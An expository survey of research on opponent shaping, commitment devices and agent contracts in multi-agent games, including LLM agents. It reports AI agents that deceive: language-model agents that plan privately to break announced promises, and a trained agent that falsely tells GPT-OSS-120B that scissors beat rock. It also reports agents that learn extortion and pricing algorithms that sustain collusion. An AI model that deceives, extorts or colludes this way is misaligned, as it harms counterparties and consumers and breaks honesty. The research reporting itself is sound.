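Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, found a game in which LOLA makes both players worse off. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. They move smoothly only if one pedals forwards and the other backwards, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Written as payoffs, the game is

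$$V_1 = 2x-(x+y)^2, \qquad V_2 = 2y-(x+y)^2.$$

Two naive learners settle where $x+y=1$, and their payoffs add up to 0. A LOLA rider pedals harder than this because it expects the other to ease off in response. When both do so, they end up at

$$x+y=\frac{1-2\eta+4\eta^2}{(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the forces sum to 1.31 and the riders' payoffs sum to −0.82. With $\eta=0.2$, the payoffs sum to −4.69. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant. *COLA* (2022) reports an earlier hypothesis that the arrogance comes from an inconsistency in LOLA, which assumes its rival is a naive learner even when the rival is another LOLA agent.

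Letcher and colleagues' own algorithm, *stable opponent shaping* (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a factor $p$ between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. It keeps $p$ small enough that the full update never points against the update the agent would make without the shaping term. Once the naive term becomes small, $p$ also cannot exceed the square of that term's size, so shaping fades out wherever a naive learner would stop. SOS riders therefore settle at $x+y=1$. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, SOS still learns tit for tat, whereas agents with no shaping term mostly defect.

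Principals might not deploy SOS even when both would earn more by doing so. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, simulated every pairing of LOLA and SOS on the tandem game, with 100 runs each and $\eta=0.1$. Two SOS agents earned more than two LOLA agents, but LOLA earned its own principal more than SOS did, whichever algorithm the other principal chose. The choice between the two algorithms is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma.

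The algebra shows how LOLA exploits SOS. A LOLA rider pedals harder whenever the sum of the forces is below 1.31, and an SOS rider eases off whenever it is above 1. The sum settles between these values, so the LOLA rider keeps pedalling harder, the SOS rider keeps easing off, and the gap between their payoffs keeps growing.

### Choosing a shaper for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Hutter's main experiments treat the choice of learner as a game between principals. Each agent can predict how its opponent will act against it, but must act without predicting with a probability of at least 0.001, so that the chain of predictions ends. Four probabilities describe its policy: how often it predicts, how often it cooperates when it doesn't predict, and how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation or defection. The ε-grounded fair bot is one such policy. The agents start with all four probabilities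 near one half, then play a one-shot game and update their policies 1,000 times. Each principal receives its agent's payoff in the final game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the other player gets 0. Two naive learners always end up defecting, even though policies that would sustain cooperation are available to them.

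Naive learners can't even preserve existing cooperation. When Hutter started two of them close to the fair bot, they cooperated at first, but cooperation began to break down after a few hundred updates. Against an opponent that nearly always reciprocates and occasionally acts at random, cooperating unconditionally scores slightly higher than reciprocating. Naive learners therefore drift towards making fewer predictions, which gives their opponents less reason to cooperate. Two LOLA agents with the same start kept cooperating, because the shaping term accounts for the fact that unconditional cooperation encourages defection.

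The next table gives a principal's average payoff when its LOLA agent assumes the opponent learning rate in the row and the opposing LOLA agent assumes the rate in the column. Every agent's actual learning rate is 1.

| Own $\eta$ | Rival's $\eta$: 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.80 | 29.55 | 29.50 | 29.71 |
| 3 | 29.37 | 29.79 | 29.08 | 29.58 |
| 10 | 29.41 | 28.70 | 28.98 | 27.59 |
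| 30 | 29.14 | 29.59 | 27.99 | 23.89 |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error, which ranges from 0.4 to 1.6. A rate of 3 is close to the best choice against every rival, and two agents that use it get almost the full 30. A principal gains nothing by making its agent look further ahead, so competition does not push rates up. If both principals choose a rate of 30, they get only 24 each, probably because the agents extrapolate the rival's current direction much too far.

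The experiment gives principals a narrow choice of agents. They can't submit one that always defects or one that learns at a different speed. Within these limits, shaping turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into an easy game for the principals.

### Choosing a shaper for chicken

Hutter's game of chicken has the same payoffs, except that both players get −30 if neither yields. With naive learners, one agent learns to yield and the other to hold firm, and small differences in their starting points decide which. Each principal therefore gets 20 on average. These are the payoffs with LOLA:

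| Own $\eta$ | Rival's $\eta$: 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.50 | 9.80 | 39.99 | 39.60 |
| 3 | 33.00 | 21.17 | 39.39 | 38.80 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 19.94 | 9.83 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 29.43 | 19.66 |

The choice of rate now matters a great deal. An agent with a rate of 3 takes almost everything from an agent with a rate of 10, and it beats one with a rate of 1 most of the time. Within the margin of error, a rate of 3 is the best choice against every rival, so both principals should choose it. They then get about 21 each, which is barely more than they get with naive learners and well below the 30 they would get if both agents yielded.

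Hutter found that an SOS agent with a rate of 3 beat one with a rate of 1. The winning agent stopped predicting its opponent and moved towards holding firm whatever its opponent did, so the opponent had to yield or receive a payoff of −30. The winner had learned on its own the kind of commitment that Schelling recommended to bargainers.

If both agents try this, they can end up with −30 each. Hutter found this outcome for pairs of LOLA agents and for pairs of SOS agents, but only when they used both the approximation in step 2 and a high opponent learning rate. The agents in the tables calculated the exact payoff after the rival's move. With exact calculation, the most likely outcome for two LOLA agents with certain intermediate rates was that both yielded.

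The three terms of the LOLA update help explain the collision. Take the two firms from the earlier game of chicken, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that their agents yield. The shaping term is

$$\eta\,(4-2x)\times(-2),$$

which is negative for every $x$. Shaping always pushes an agent towards holding firm, because yielding less gives the rival more reason to yield. Now suppose both agents are holding firm, so that $x=y=0$. The naive term is 1, since either would gain by yielding. The anticipating term is $-2\eta$ and the shaping term is $-8\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.1, the total is negative and both agents go on holding firm, each expecting the other to give way.

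SOS doesn't prevent this if $\eta$ is above 1/2. The sum of the naive and anticipating terms is then already negative, and SOS only checks that the shaping term doesn't reverse their combined direction, not that the agent has anticipated its rival correctly.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can make its rival cooperate only by offering cooperation in return, so two agents trying to shape each other's learning push towards the same outcome, which both prefer to mutual defection. In chicken, an agent makes its rival yield by refusing to yield itself. Each player prefers a different equilibrium, so the two agents push towards incompatible outcomes and end up in a commitment race during learning.

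### Shapers that care about the other side

*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of these failures. It shows that LOLA, SOS and several related algorithms approximate a Stackelberg strategy. LOLA approximates the rival's best reply with a single gradient step, and other methods use many. If both players choose Stackelberg strategies, neither gets the follower it expects. This does no harm in games where the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Levi and colleagues call games where they don't, such as chicken, *non-coincidental games*.

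Their remedy keeps the assumption that the rival will reply selfishly but changes what the agent maximises. If $y^*(x)$ is the rival's best reply to $x$, the agent chooses

$$x^*_{\mathrm{WE}}=\arg\max_x\; w\big(x,\,y^*(x)\big),$$

where $w$ is a welfare function. When both players choose in this way, the result is a *welfare equilibrium*. A greedy agent sets $w$ to its own payoff, which gives the Stackelberg strategy again. An egalitarian agent sets it to the lower of the two payoffs, and a third kind minimises the difference between them.

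In the firms' game of chicken, an egalitarian agent yields half the time. If it yielded less often, its rival would yield and get less than 2. If it yielded more often, its rival would hold firm and the agent would get at most 1. Two egalitarian agents therefore play the equilibrium in which both firms randomise, and each earns 2 on average instead of the 3 each would get if both always yielded. A stubborn agent would also earn 2 on average against an egalitarian one, so the rival principal gains nothing by deploying a stubborn agent.

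No single welfare function works in every game. For example, if two players want to meet but prefer different places, the egalitarian function scores both places equally, so two egalitarian agents may go to different ones. Levi and colleagues have the agent choose among welfare functions by trial and error. It plays many episodes, starting afresh each time, and comes to favour whichever function has brought it the highest reward. In chicken, this agent chose the greedy function against a naive learner, but two such agents both abandoned it when they played each other. Firms could use this method only where they can tolerate the early collisions.

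In the tandem example, Levi and colleagues find that a principal does better with an egalitarian rider than a greedy one, whichever type the other principal chooses. They limit each rider's force to between −2 and 3. Two greedy riders both choose 3 and get −30 each, whereas an egalitarian rider paired with a greedy one gets −11.24. Two egalitarian riders both choose 1/2 and get 0 each, whereas a greedy rider paired with an egalitarian one gets −6.24. In Hutter's simulations, by contrast, the more aggressive algorithm did better against either opponent.

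The studies' results differ because Hutter's SOS rider keeps adjusting after the first move, so it gives way to a rider that pushes hard. Levi and colleagues' egalitarian rider chooses 1/2 and stays there, so pushing against it achieves nothing. An agent that keeps learning can therefore be a worse choice for its principal than one that doesn't.

### Learning to shape by experience

An agent can also learn to shape its rival's learning without a formula for the rival's updates. *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a memory that spans many episodes. A naive rival updates its policy between episodes, so the agent can see how the rival changes, and it learns to maximise its total reward over all the episodes. It doesn't need to know the rival's parameters, payoffs or learning rule.

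A rival usually learns from a batch of episodes at once, so a single action has only about $1/B$ of the influence on what the rival learns, where $B$ is the number of episodes in the batch. Meulemans and colleagues' algorithm corrects for this by giving rewards in the current episode a weight of $1/B$ relative to rewards in later ones. They report that an earlier method, M-FOS, puts too much weight on the current episode, and that agents trained with it in their experiments ended up defecting against each other.

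Against naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned *extortion*. An extorting agent cooperates just often enough that its rival does best by cooperating, and defects the rest of the time. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each kept giving the other a reason to cooperate more, and both became cooperative. But agents that trained from the beginning only against other shapers (agents that influence their rivals' learning) never stopped defecting against each other. To become cooperative, they had to train in a mixed group, where they learned from naive learners that they could influence others and from fellow shapers that extortion doesn't work.

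This may also explain why LOLA agents cooperate. Each one predicts how a naive learner would respond, starting that simulated learner from its rival's actual policy. With few prediction steps, the simulated learner still resembles another shaper, but Meulemans and colleagues found that with 20 steps it behaves like an ordinary naive learner, so two LOLA agents try to extort each other and both earn little.

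Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that the naive learners needn't be separate agents. They trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything so far, on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, which set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents weren't told whom they were facing. On average across ten training runs, they learned to cooperate with each other.

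To beat so many strategies, an agent has to work out what its opponent is doing and adapt within the game, without changing its weights. This adaptation makes it vulnerable to extortion. When Weis and colleagues froze the weights of an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When they trained two extorting agents against each other, both became more cooperative, as in the earlier study.

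Cooperation disappeared when the agents faced only other learning agents, or when the researchers told each agent whom it was facing. An agent that already knows its opponent has no need to adapt during the game, so the opponent can't influence it. More information about a rival prevented these agents from learning to cooperate, although it makes cooperation possible for programs that read each other's code.

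An agent's training opponents also affect how well it does in chicken. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments between shaping algorithms, using the same chicken payoffs as the firms' game. M-FOS and a related method, SHAPER, had trained only against naive learners. They refused to yield and collided with other agents that did the same. They had the two lowest scores against copies of themselves, and M-FOS came last overall. A naive learner came second of seven, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it came eighth of nine.

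Lee and colleagues' own entry, DUOS, came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma and third in chicken. Its learning rule is a neural network, which they trained to produce updates that earn the agent as much as possible over a series of 100 matches. By the end of its matches with DUOS, a naive learner cooperated in 93 percent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16 percent. When the researchers had DUOS play its final policy unchanged from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14 percent of rounds. The learner's high rate of cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy over the matches.

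Two copies of DUOS cooperated almost completely by the end. However, DUOS played copies of itself in 40 percent of its training, and each copy in those games received the average of the two payoffs, so neither had a reason to exploit the other. A principal that trained its agent on its own payoff alone might get a different result.

### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, were the first to test shaping between language models. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, which chose actions by producing a single word or letter. One copy, the naive learner, updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, also had a running count of past outcomes in its prompt and updated its weights only after five episodes, so it could learn how its behaviour had changed its opponent. The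 table shows average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

In a *stag hunt*, mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both players, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who plays safe, so both may play safe. The shaper led its opponent to mutual cooperation, and both gained. In chicken, two naive learners ended at one of the two unequal outcomes, whereas the shaper always steered play to the one it preferred.

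The result in the Prisoner's Dilemma is too extreme to be ordinary extortion, because the naive learner earned 0.10 when it could have earned 1 by always defecting. The shaper first kept its opponent cooperating, then slowly stopped cooperating itself, and the opponent apparently never learned to switch to defecting. A learner that explored more might have done so. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave one shaper a false goal that ranked mutual cooperation highest. This shaper led its opponent to cooperate, and the opponent earned 2.86 a round instead of 1.

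In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) wanted agents that cooperate with each other and resist exploitation. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning makes language models greedy. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, models from several families initially earned more than greedy players would, but all learned to defect during training.

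They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. The method multiplies the rival's advantage from each action by the sum of the agent's own recent advantages, then adds the result to the action's usual score. Training therefore reinforces actions that help the rival when the agent has recently done well, and actions that hurt the rival when the agent has done badly. The agent learns to reciprocate without LOLA's calculation of the rival's updates, which would be impractical for a language model.

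One of their games allows conversation. In each round, both agents receive a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and whoever has the better hand values each coin at 10 instead of 1. The agents exchange messages and then each proposes how many coins to take. They earn most if they tell the truth and give all the coins to the agent that values them more. The average payoffs per round let us write down the game that two principals would face:

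| | Rival deploys a shaper | Rival deploys a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a shaper | 41.6, 41.6 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Deploy a greedy agent | 30.0, 26.2 | 27.5, 27.5 |

The principals are in a stag hunt. Neither gains by switching alone, whether both deploy shapers or both deploy greedy agents. A principal that deploys a shaper when its rival deploys a greedy agent loses only 1.3. Deploying an agent that had learned to maximise the sum of both payoffs would be much riskier, because such an agent earned 17.5 to a greedy opponent's 50.6.

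The shaper also withstood an opponent trained specifically to beat it. When Piche and colleagues froze the shaper and trained a selfish agent against it, the selfish agent learned to cooperate. They repeated the training against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they set to reason only briefly, and the agent learned to exploit it. This agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. Larger models don't reliably do better in other games either. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested models in a hiding game against an opponent that models how others learn, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter version in both roles.

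Training a shaper is still unreliable. Two of Piche and colleagues' eight training runs ended in greedy agents, and all three runs using the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced garbled text. Training also requires the other player's rewards. These were available in the experiments because each agent trained against current and earlier versions of itself, but a firm would have to know its rival's payoffs well enough to simulate them.

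## Whether a commitment will be kept

A commitment is *observable* if others can see what it is, and *credible* if they have reason to believe its owner will keep it. Suppose a petrol station publishes its pricing agent's code, which matches whatever price the rival sets. The rival reads the code and raises its price. Overnight the station replaces the agent with one that always prices low, and the next day the station earns 3 while the rival earns 0. The rival had seen the rule perfectly, without the slight noise in Bagwell's argument, but nothing stopped the station's owner from replacing it.

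A commitment can also bind the party that made it without anyone else knowing. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of a Soviet system that could reportedly launch a nuclear counterattack based on sensor readings alone. The Soviet Union hardly mentioned the system to outsiders, which made it a poor deterrent.

### How commitments come undone

Economists who study competing contracts have long objected that delegation may fail as a commitment because an owner can secretly change its agent's instructions. In Fershtman and Judd's quantity-setting example, a visible contract that rewards sales earns the owner 448, because the rival cuts its output to 16 units. Once the rival has done so, the owner would earn 484 with a manager who maximises profit and makes 22 units. The owner therefore has a reason to replace the contract secretly. A rival that foresees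 this ignores the contract and makes 20 units, and both firms again earn 400.

An owner at least needs a human manager's consent to change the contract, though the two can share the extra 36. The owner of a software agent doesn't need its consent. Owners who renegotiate openly are in a better position because the rival can respond to the final contract.

Retraining can undo a commitment even if the owner doesn't intend it to. If an owner keeps training a stubborn agent on its results in the game of chicken, the agent will learn to yield to an equally stubborn rival, even though it was supposed to hold firm in that situation. Freezing the agent's weights prevents this, but an owner that rents its model from a supplier may not control when the model changes. Owners also have good reasons to update their software, such as a change in costs, and a rival may find it hard to tell a routine update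 from a betrayal.

Two other weaknesses have received direct experimental study. People may override their agents, and agents may break promises that they made themselves.

### How long a commitment must last

A commitment has to last long enough for the rival to respond and for the owner to benefit from the response. If the two firms in the quantity example compete repeatedly, an owner that secretly changes its contract gains 36 per round until the rival's agent notices the lower output. The firms then gradually return to 20 units each, and the owner earns 48 less per round than it did under the contract. A patient owner whose rival's agent learns quickly would therefore keep the contract even if it were not binding, while an owner that expected to leave the market soon would change it.

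In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) show that temporary commitments can be enough to keep prices high. In their model, each of two sellers chooses an algorithm that sets its price according to the rival's current price. The algorithms react to each other almost instantly, but the sellers can replace them only at random times. A seller with the chance to replace its algorithm can first test a few prices to see how the rival's algorithm responds, so neither seller has to publish its algorithm.

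If there are only two prices, there are four possible algorithms: always price low, always price high, match the rival, or do the opposite of the rival. Suppose both petrol stations always price low. In an ordinary repeated game this is an equilibrium, but here it unravels:

1. The first station gets a chance to revise and switches to matching. This costs it nothing, because the rival is pricing low and so both still price low.
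2. When the rival next revises, it faces an algorithm that will match any price. It can keep earning 1 by pricing low, or switch to matching, start with a high price and earn 2.
3. Both stations now match each other at the high price. An owner who revises later can't gain by undercutting, because the other station's software would match the cut before many customers had noticed.

Each station only needs the other's software to stay in place for much longer than it takes to react to a price, so neither has to trust the other's intentions.

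How much a seller cares about later revisions depends on the effective discount factor,

$$\beta = \frac{\mu}{r+\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average number of chances to revise per year and $r$ is the interest rate. With five revisions a year and 5 percent interest, $\beta$ is about 0.99. At this value, a station facing a rival that always prices high would undercut it first. It would earn 3 instead of 2 until the rival revised, then 1 instead of 2 until its own next revision, and the gain slightly outweighs the loss because it comes sooner. But the rival would respond by switching to matching, and both would end up at the high price anyway.

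Lamba and Zhuk prove that with more than two prices, both sellers earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns roughly half the monopoly profit or more. The other may earn less, because some equilibria divide the profit unequally.

These results assume that a seller's choice depends only on the algorithm its rival is using now, not on their past behavior. Lamba and Zhuk also simulated the two-price game without this assumption, using the same payoffs as the petrol stations. High prices were the only outcome when $\beta$ was 0.4, but when it was 0.85 the sellers could also keep prices low forever. At 5 percent interest, a $\beta$ of 0.4 means revising the software about once in 30 years, and 0.85 means about once in three and a half. Real sellers revise more often than that, so almost any outcome is possible in theory. Lamba and Zhuk reply that low prices would then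 depend on implausibly intricate strategies. In one example, the sellers respond to a single switch to matching with 13 consecutive choices of "always low", followed by an irregular series of other algorithms.

### Owners who can override their agents

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested whether people would let a collusive algorithm set their prices. The 300 participants played in pairs as competing firms. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm as long as it charged no more than 4. If both charged 4, each earned 120 a round, but a firm that undercut the other by charging 3 earned 180 for one round. After every round the game had a 95 percent chance of continuing, and each participant played five games with changing partners.

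The researchers had trained the algorithm in advance, and it didn't learn during the experiment. It charged 4 in the first round and continued to do so as long as both firms charged 4. If either firm charged a different price, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4. No opponent could earn more by exploiting it than by cooperating with it. Participants practised against it and saw how well it had performed in an earlier experiment.

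One group of 100 set their own prices. Another could delegate to the algorithm at the start of each game but then had to accept its prices until the game ended. The third could ask for its recommendations and override them in any round. Between 45 and 86 percent of participants used the algorithm, depending on the group and the game. On average, 53 percent used it when the decision was binding and 82 percent when they could override it. Use of the algorithm declined in both groups as they gained experience.

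Access to the algorithm didn't keep prices high. In the first game, prices were 0.64 higher with binding delegation than without an algorithm, but 0.43 lower with recommendations. By the fifth game, the average market price was 3.12 without an algorithm, 2.72 with binding delegation and 2.22 with recommendations. Across all five games, prices with binding delegation did not differ significantly from those without an algorithm.

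Average profits per round in the group with binding delegation show that the commitment itself worked:

| | Rival delegates | Rival sets own prices |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 120, 120 | 57, 95 |
| Set own prices | 95, 57 | 50, 50 |

When both participants delegated, they earned the full monopoly profit in every round. Delegating also earned more on average, whatever the rival did. But in about a third of the pairings between an algorithm and a person who set their own prices, the person undercut the algorithm, charged 1 in the next round to end the punishment, and then undercut it again. This earns the person 105 a round on average, less than the 120 from cooperating, but leaves the algorithm's owner with only 15. Normann and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted to beat their opponents more than they wanted to earn money. Schelling's argument requires a rival that acts in its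 own interest, and a binding commitment is worth much less against one that doesn't. Owners who had lost money this way had a reason not to delegate again.

Participants who received only recommendations were not committed to following them. Pairs in which both participants used the algorithm earned 69 each instead of 120. People often charged much less than 4 when the algorithm recommended 4, and they charged more than 1 between 32 and 43 percent of the time when it recommended 1. Charging more than 1 prolonged the punishment, because the algorithm would end it only after both firms charged 1. Normann and colleagues think participants lost faith in the advice when following it seemed costly.

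The right to override also made it harder to tell who was using the algorithm. With binding delegation, participants' average estimate of the chance that their rival had used it was 81 percent when the rival had and 38 percent when it hadn't. When the algorithm only made recommendations, these figures were 59 and 46 percent. A firm that keeps the right to intervene may therefore make its use of an algorithm harder to observe, as well as making its commitment less credible.

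### Agents that break their promises

An owner who never intervenes still depends on the agent to keep its word. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language model agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, saw everyone's announcements, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the one it had announced.

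The same model could be scrupulous in one game and almost completely unreliable in another. The table shows how often agents did not do what they had announced, in groups of five using the same model.

| Model | Game with fewer broken promises | Game with more broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link: 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma: 96.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons: 10.2% | El Farol Bar: 98.6% |
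| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link: 0% | Volunteer's Dilemma: 61.9% |

In Weakest Link, the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, so misleading the others is rarely useful. In the Diner's Dilemma, the group splits the bill, so each diner is tempted to order something expensive. In El Farol, players decide whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half the group go. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one player must make a sacrifice or everybody loses. The Tragedy of the Commons is a fishing game in which the fish population collapses if the group catches too much.

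Where agents broke the most promises, their private plans had usually announced the breach in advance. More than 90 percent of the broken promises in these cases followed a plan to say one thing and do another. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was an exception, with only 4.5 percent planned. (A written plan may not reflect how a model really reaches its decision.)

Breaking a promise doesn't always hurt the other players. Llama broke 98.4 percent of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one. Its agents earned 2.99 each, while GPT-5.2's agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2, the game's Nash equilibrium payoff. A rival that looked only at the rate of broken promises would judge the two models equally untrustworthy.

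Experience sometimes made agents more honest. Claude broke every promise in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent in each later round. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises rose from 10 percent to more than 30 percent.

When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others ignored them. This led to payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. A principal therefore can't infer how reliable another agent's promise is from how its own agent treats promises. These experiments measure what agents do when nothing enforces their promises, and the rates may not hold for other models or prompts.

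### Who can undo it?

Leskelä classifies the ways AI systems might make credible commitments to each other. They could read each other's workings, ask a much more capable arbitrator to judge their intentions, or rely on chains of trust, in which A believes C because B vouches for it. They could also use simple automatic devices, deploy delegates with different goals, or depend on their reputations. Leskelä finds serious weaknesses in all of these. Reputation, for example, is weak evidence of what a system will do when the stakes are so high that no later interaction matters.

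The taxonomy is less useful for agents that have owners. Leskelä defines the ability to commit as the ability to give others an accurate model of one's future behaviour. A rival could have a perfect model of a pricing agent and still lose out when the owner replaces the agent. Leskelä points out that delegating must itself be credible, but for competing principals this is the main difficulty, not just a weakness of one approach among several. It makes more sense for them to compare commitment devices by who could undo each one.

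### Contracts between agents

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares contracts that run as code with contracts that someone has to interpret. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a game in which two language model agents cross a board of red and blue squares. An agent gives up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards neither can reach the goal alone. An agent scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing if it doesn't.

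The agents can promise to pay later for each other's moves, but these promises aren't binding without a contract. Across six models, agents failed to keep an average of 32 percent of them. The rate was 1 percent for Haiku 4.5 and 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

With a coded contract, the agents first negotiate which squares each will pay for. A separate language model, the judge, turns their agreement into a short structured file that both agents must accept. The game then makes the payments automatically, and an agent that has run out of the necessary chips scores zero. With a natural-language contract, the judge instead rereads the whole negotiation at every turn and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move.

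On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time with coded contracts, 61 percent with no contract and 46 percent with natural-language contracts. Under both kinds of contract, agents agreed to cover about 1.3 squares for each other when each needed two, so they still had to trade during the game. But agents with natural-language contracts proposed half as many further trades and more often refused trades on the grounds that they already had a contract. Their vague contracts seem to have given them false confidence.

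The benefits also depended on bargaining power. On boards where only one agent needed help, coded contracts raised that agent's average score by 68 percent, while the stronger agent had no significant gain. A principal in the stronger position would have little reason to sign such a contract. The agents always played against copies of themselves, so the results don't show how contracts work between different models.

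Both sides of a coded contract must trust whoever runs the code, but they can check the judge's wording before they accept it. If the contract is interpreted instead, they must trust the judge at every move.

### Learning what to sign

Agents in CT-Bench negotiate in words. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) instead train agents by trial and error to make binding agreements. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all the agents commit, they take the proposed actions, but if any agent declines, they all choose freely.

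In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. A player that proposes to defect can expect the other to decline, after which both defect. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the agents still have to find the better one. The training method, *differentiable commitment learning*, helps by letting each agent calculate how its proposal affects the other's willingness to commit. It resembles LOLA, except that each agent influences which proposals the other accepts rather than what the other learns. An optional addition penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement.

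The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, but they settled on defecting when there was no agreement. They also learned to decline when the other agent proposed to defect, so an opponent that always proposed to defect couldn't exploit them.

Another of their games shows why some commitments have to cover more than one round. In each round, a player can do the other a favour, giving up 1 so that the other gains 2. If both or neither do a favour in the same round, each gets 0. They can average 0.5 each by taking turns, but whoever has just received a favour has no reason to return it. Zhu and colleagues found that agents learned to alternate when they could commit to several rounds at once.

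The agents learn what to agree to, but the environment enforces the agreement by carrying out the actions once everyone has committed. Two firms using this method would need something outside both of them to do this, and they would have to trust whoever operated it.

### Trusted hardware and smart contracts

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes hardware that lets a firm prove which agent it is running. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. It can produce a cryptographic proof, called *remote attestation*, that it is running a particular program. On recent Nvidia chips, running a language model in a trusted execution environment slows it by less than 7 percent.

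Attestation shows what is running now, but the owner may still be able to switch the machine off and deploy a different agent tomorrow. If rivals demand a fresh proof before each transaction, they will notice the change. Any renegotiation is then open, which is much less damaging than secret renegotiation. To prevent replacement, the owner would also have to give the protected program sole control of something a new agent would need, such as the account that holds the firm's money.

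The two sides must trust the chip's manufacturer and its design. Researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing and memory access patterns.

Schlegel and Sun focus mainly on a different kind of commitment, the commitment to forget. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once it has seen the information it no longer needs to pay. An agent inside protected hardware could inspect the information, decide whether to buy it, and provably delete it if not. In the same way, the country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example might be able to prove its strength to an inspector that would then forget the weak point in the country's defences.

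*Smart contracts* are programs that run on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Schelling's house buyer could place his bet through a smart contract that nobody can cancel, so the seller would have no third party to pay off.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that these devices still leave some people with power over the outcome. The party that decides the order in which transactions enter the record can see what others have committed to, work out the consequences, and insert its own transaction just before or after theirs. An auctioneer could similarly look at all the bids in a second-price auction and add a fake one just below the highest. Attackers could also stop a rival's commitment from arriving in time.

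A smart contract also acts only on the information it receives. It can hold a station's deposit and pay it to the rival if the station prices low, but somebody has to report the price at the pump, and both stations must trust that report. The deposit must exceed what the station could gain by cheating. Sun and colleagues point out that penalties fail when cheating offers a small chance of an enormous gain, and mention a loss of 20 million dollars in one such case.

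Cryptography can also prove that a neural network produced a particular output, without special hardware. In 2023 this took 10 to 20 times as long as running the network normally, for models about the size of GPT-2.

### Mediators that act for both sides

Two principals could delegate to the same agent, a *mediator* that follows a published rule. Suppose the petrol stations' mediator prices high for both if both delegate, and prices low for a station that delegates alone. A station that delegates earns 2 if its rival also delegates, 1 if the rival prices low, and 3 if the rival prices high. It could never earn more by setting its own price. Both stations pricing low for themselves remains an equilibrium, but neither risks anything by delegating.

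Mediators that have to learn their own rule are less dependable. Zhu and colleagues tested one that tried to maximise the players' total payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It did better than no mechanism but worse than their own method. A version with an added constraint, meant to ensure players would want to follow the mediator, didn't settle on either cooperation or defection.

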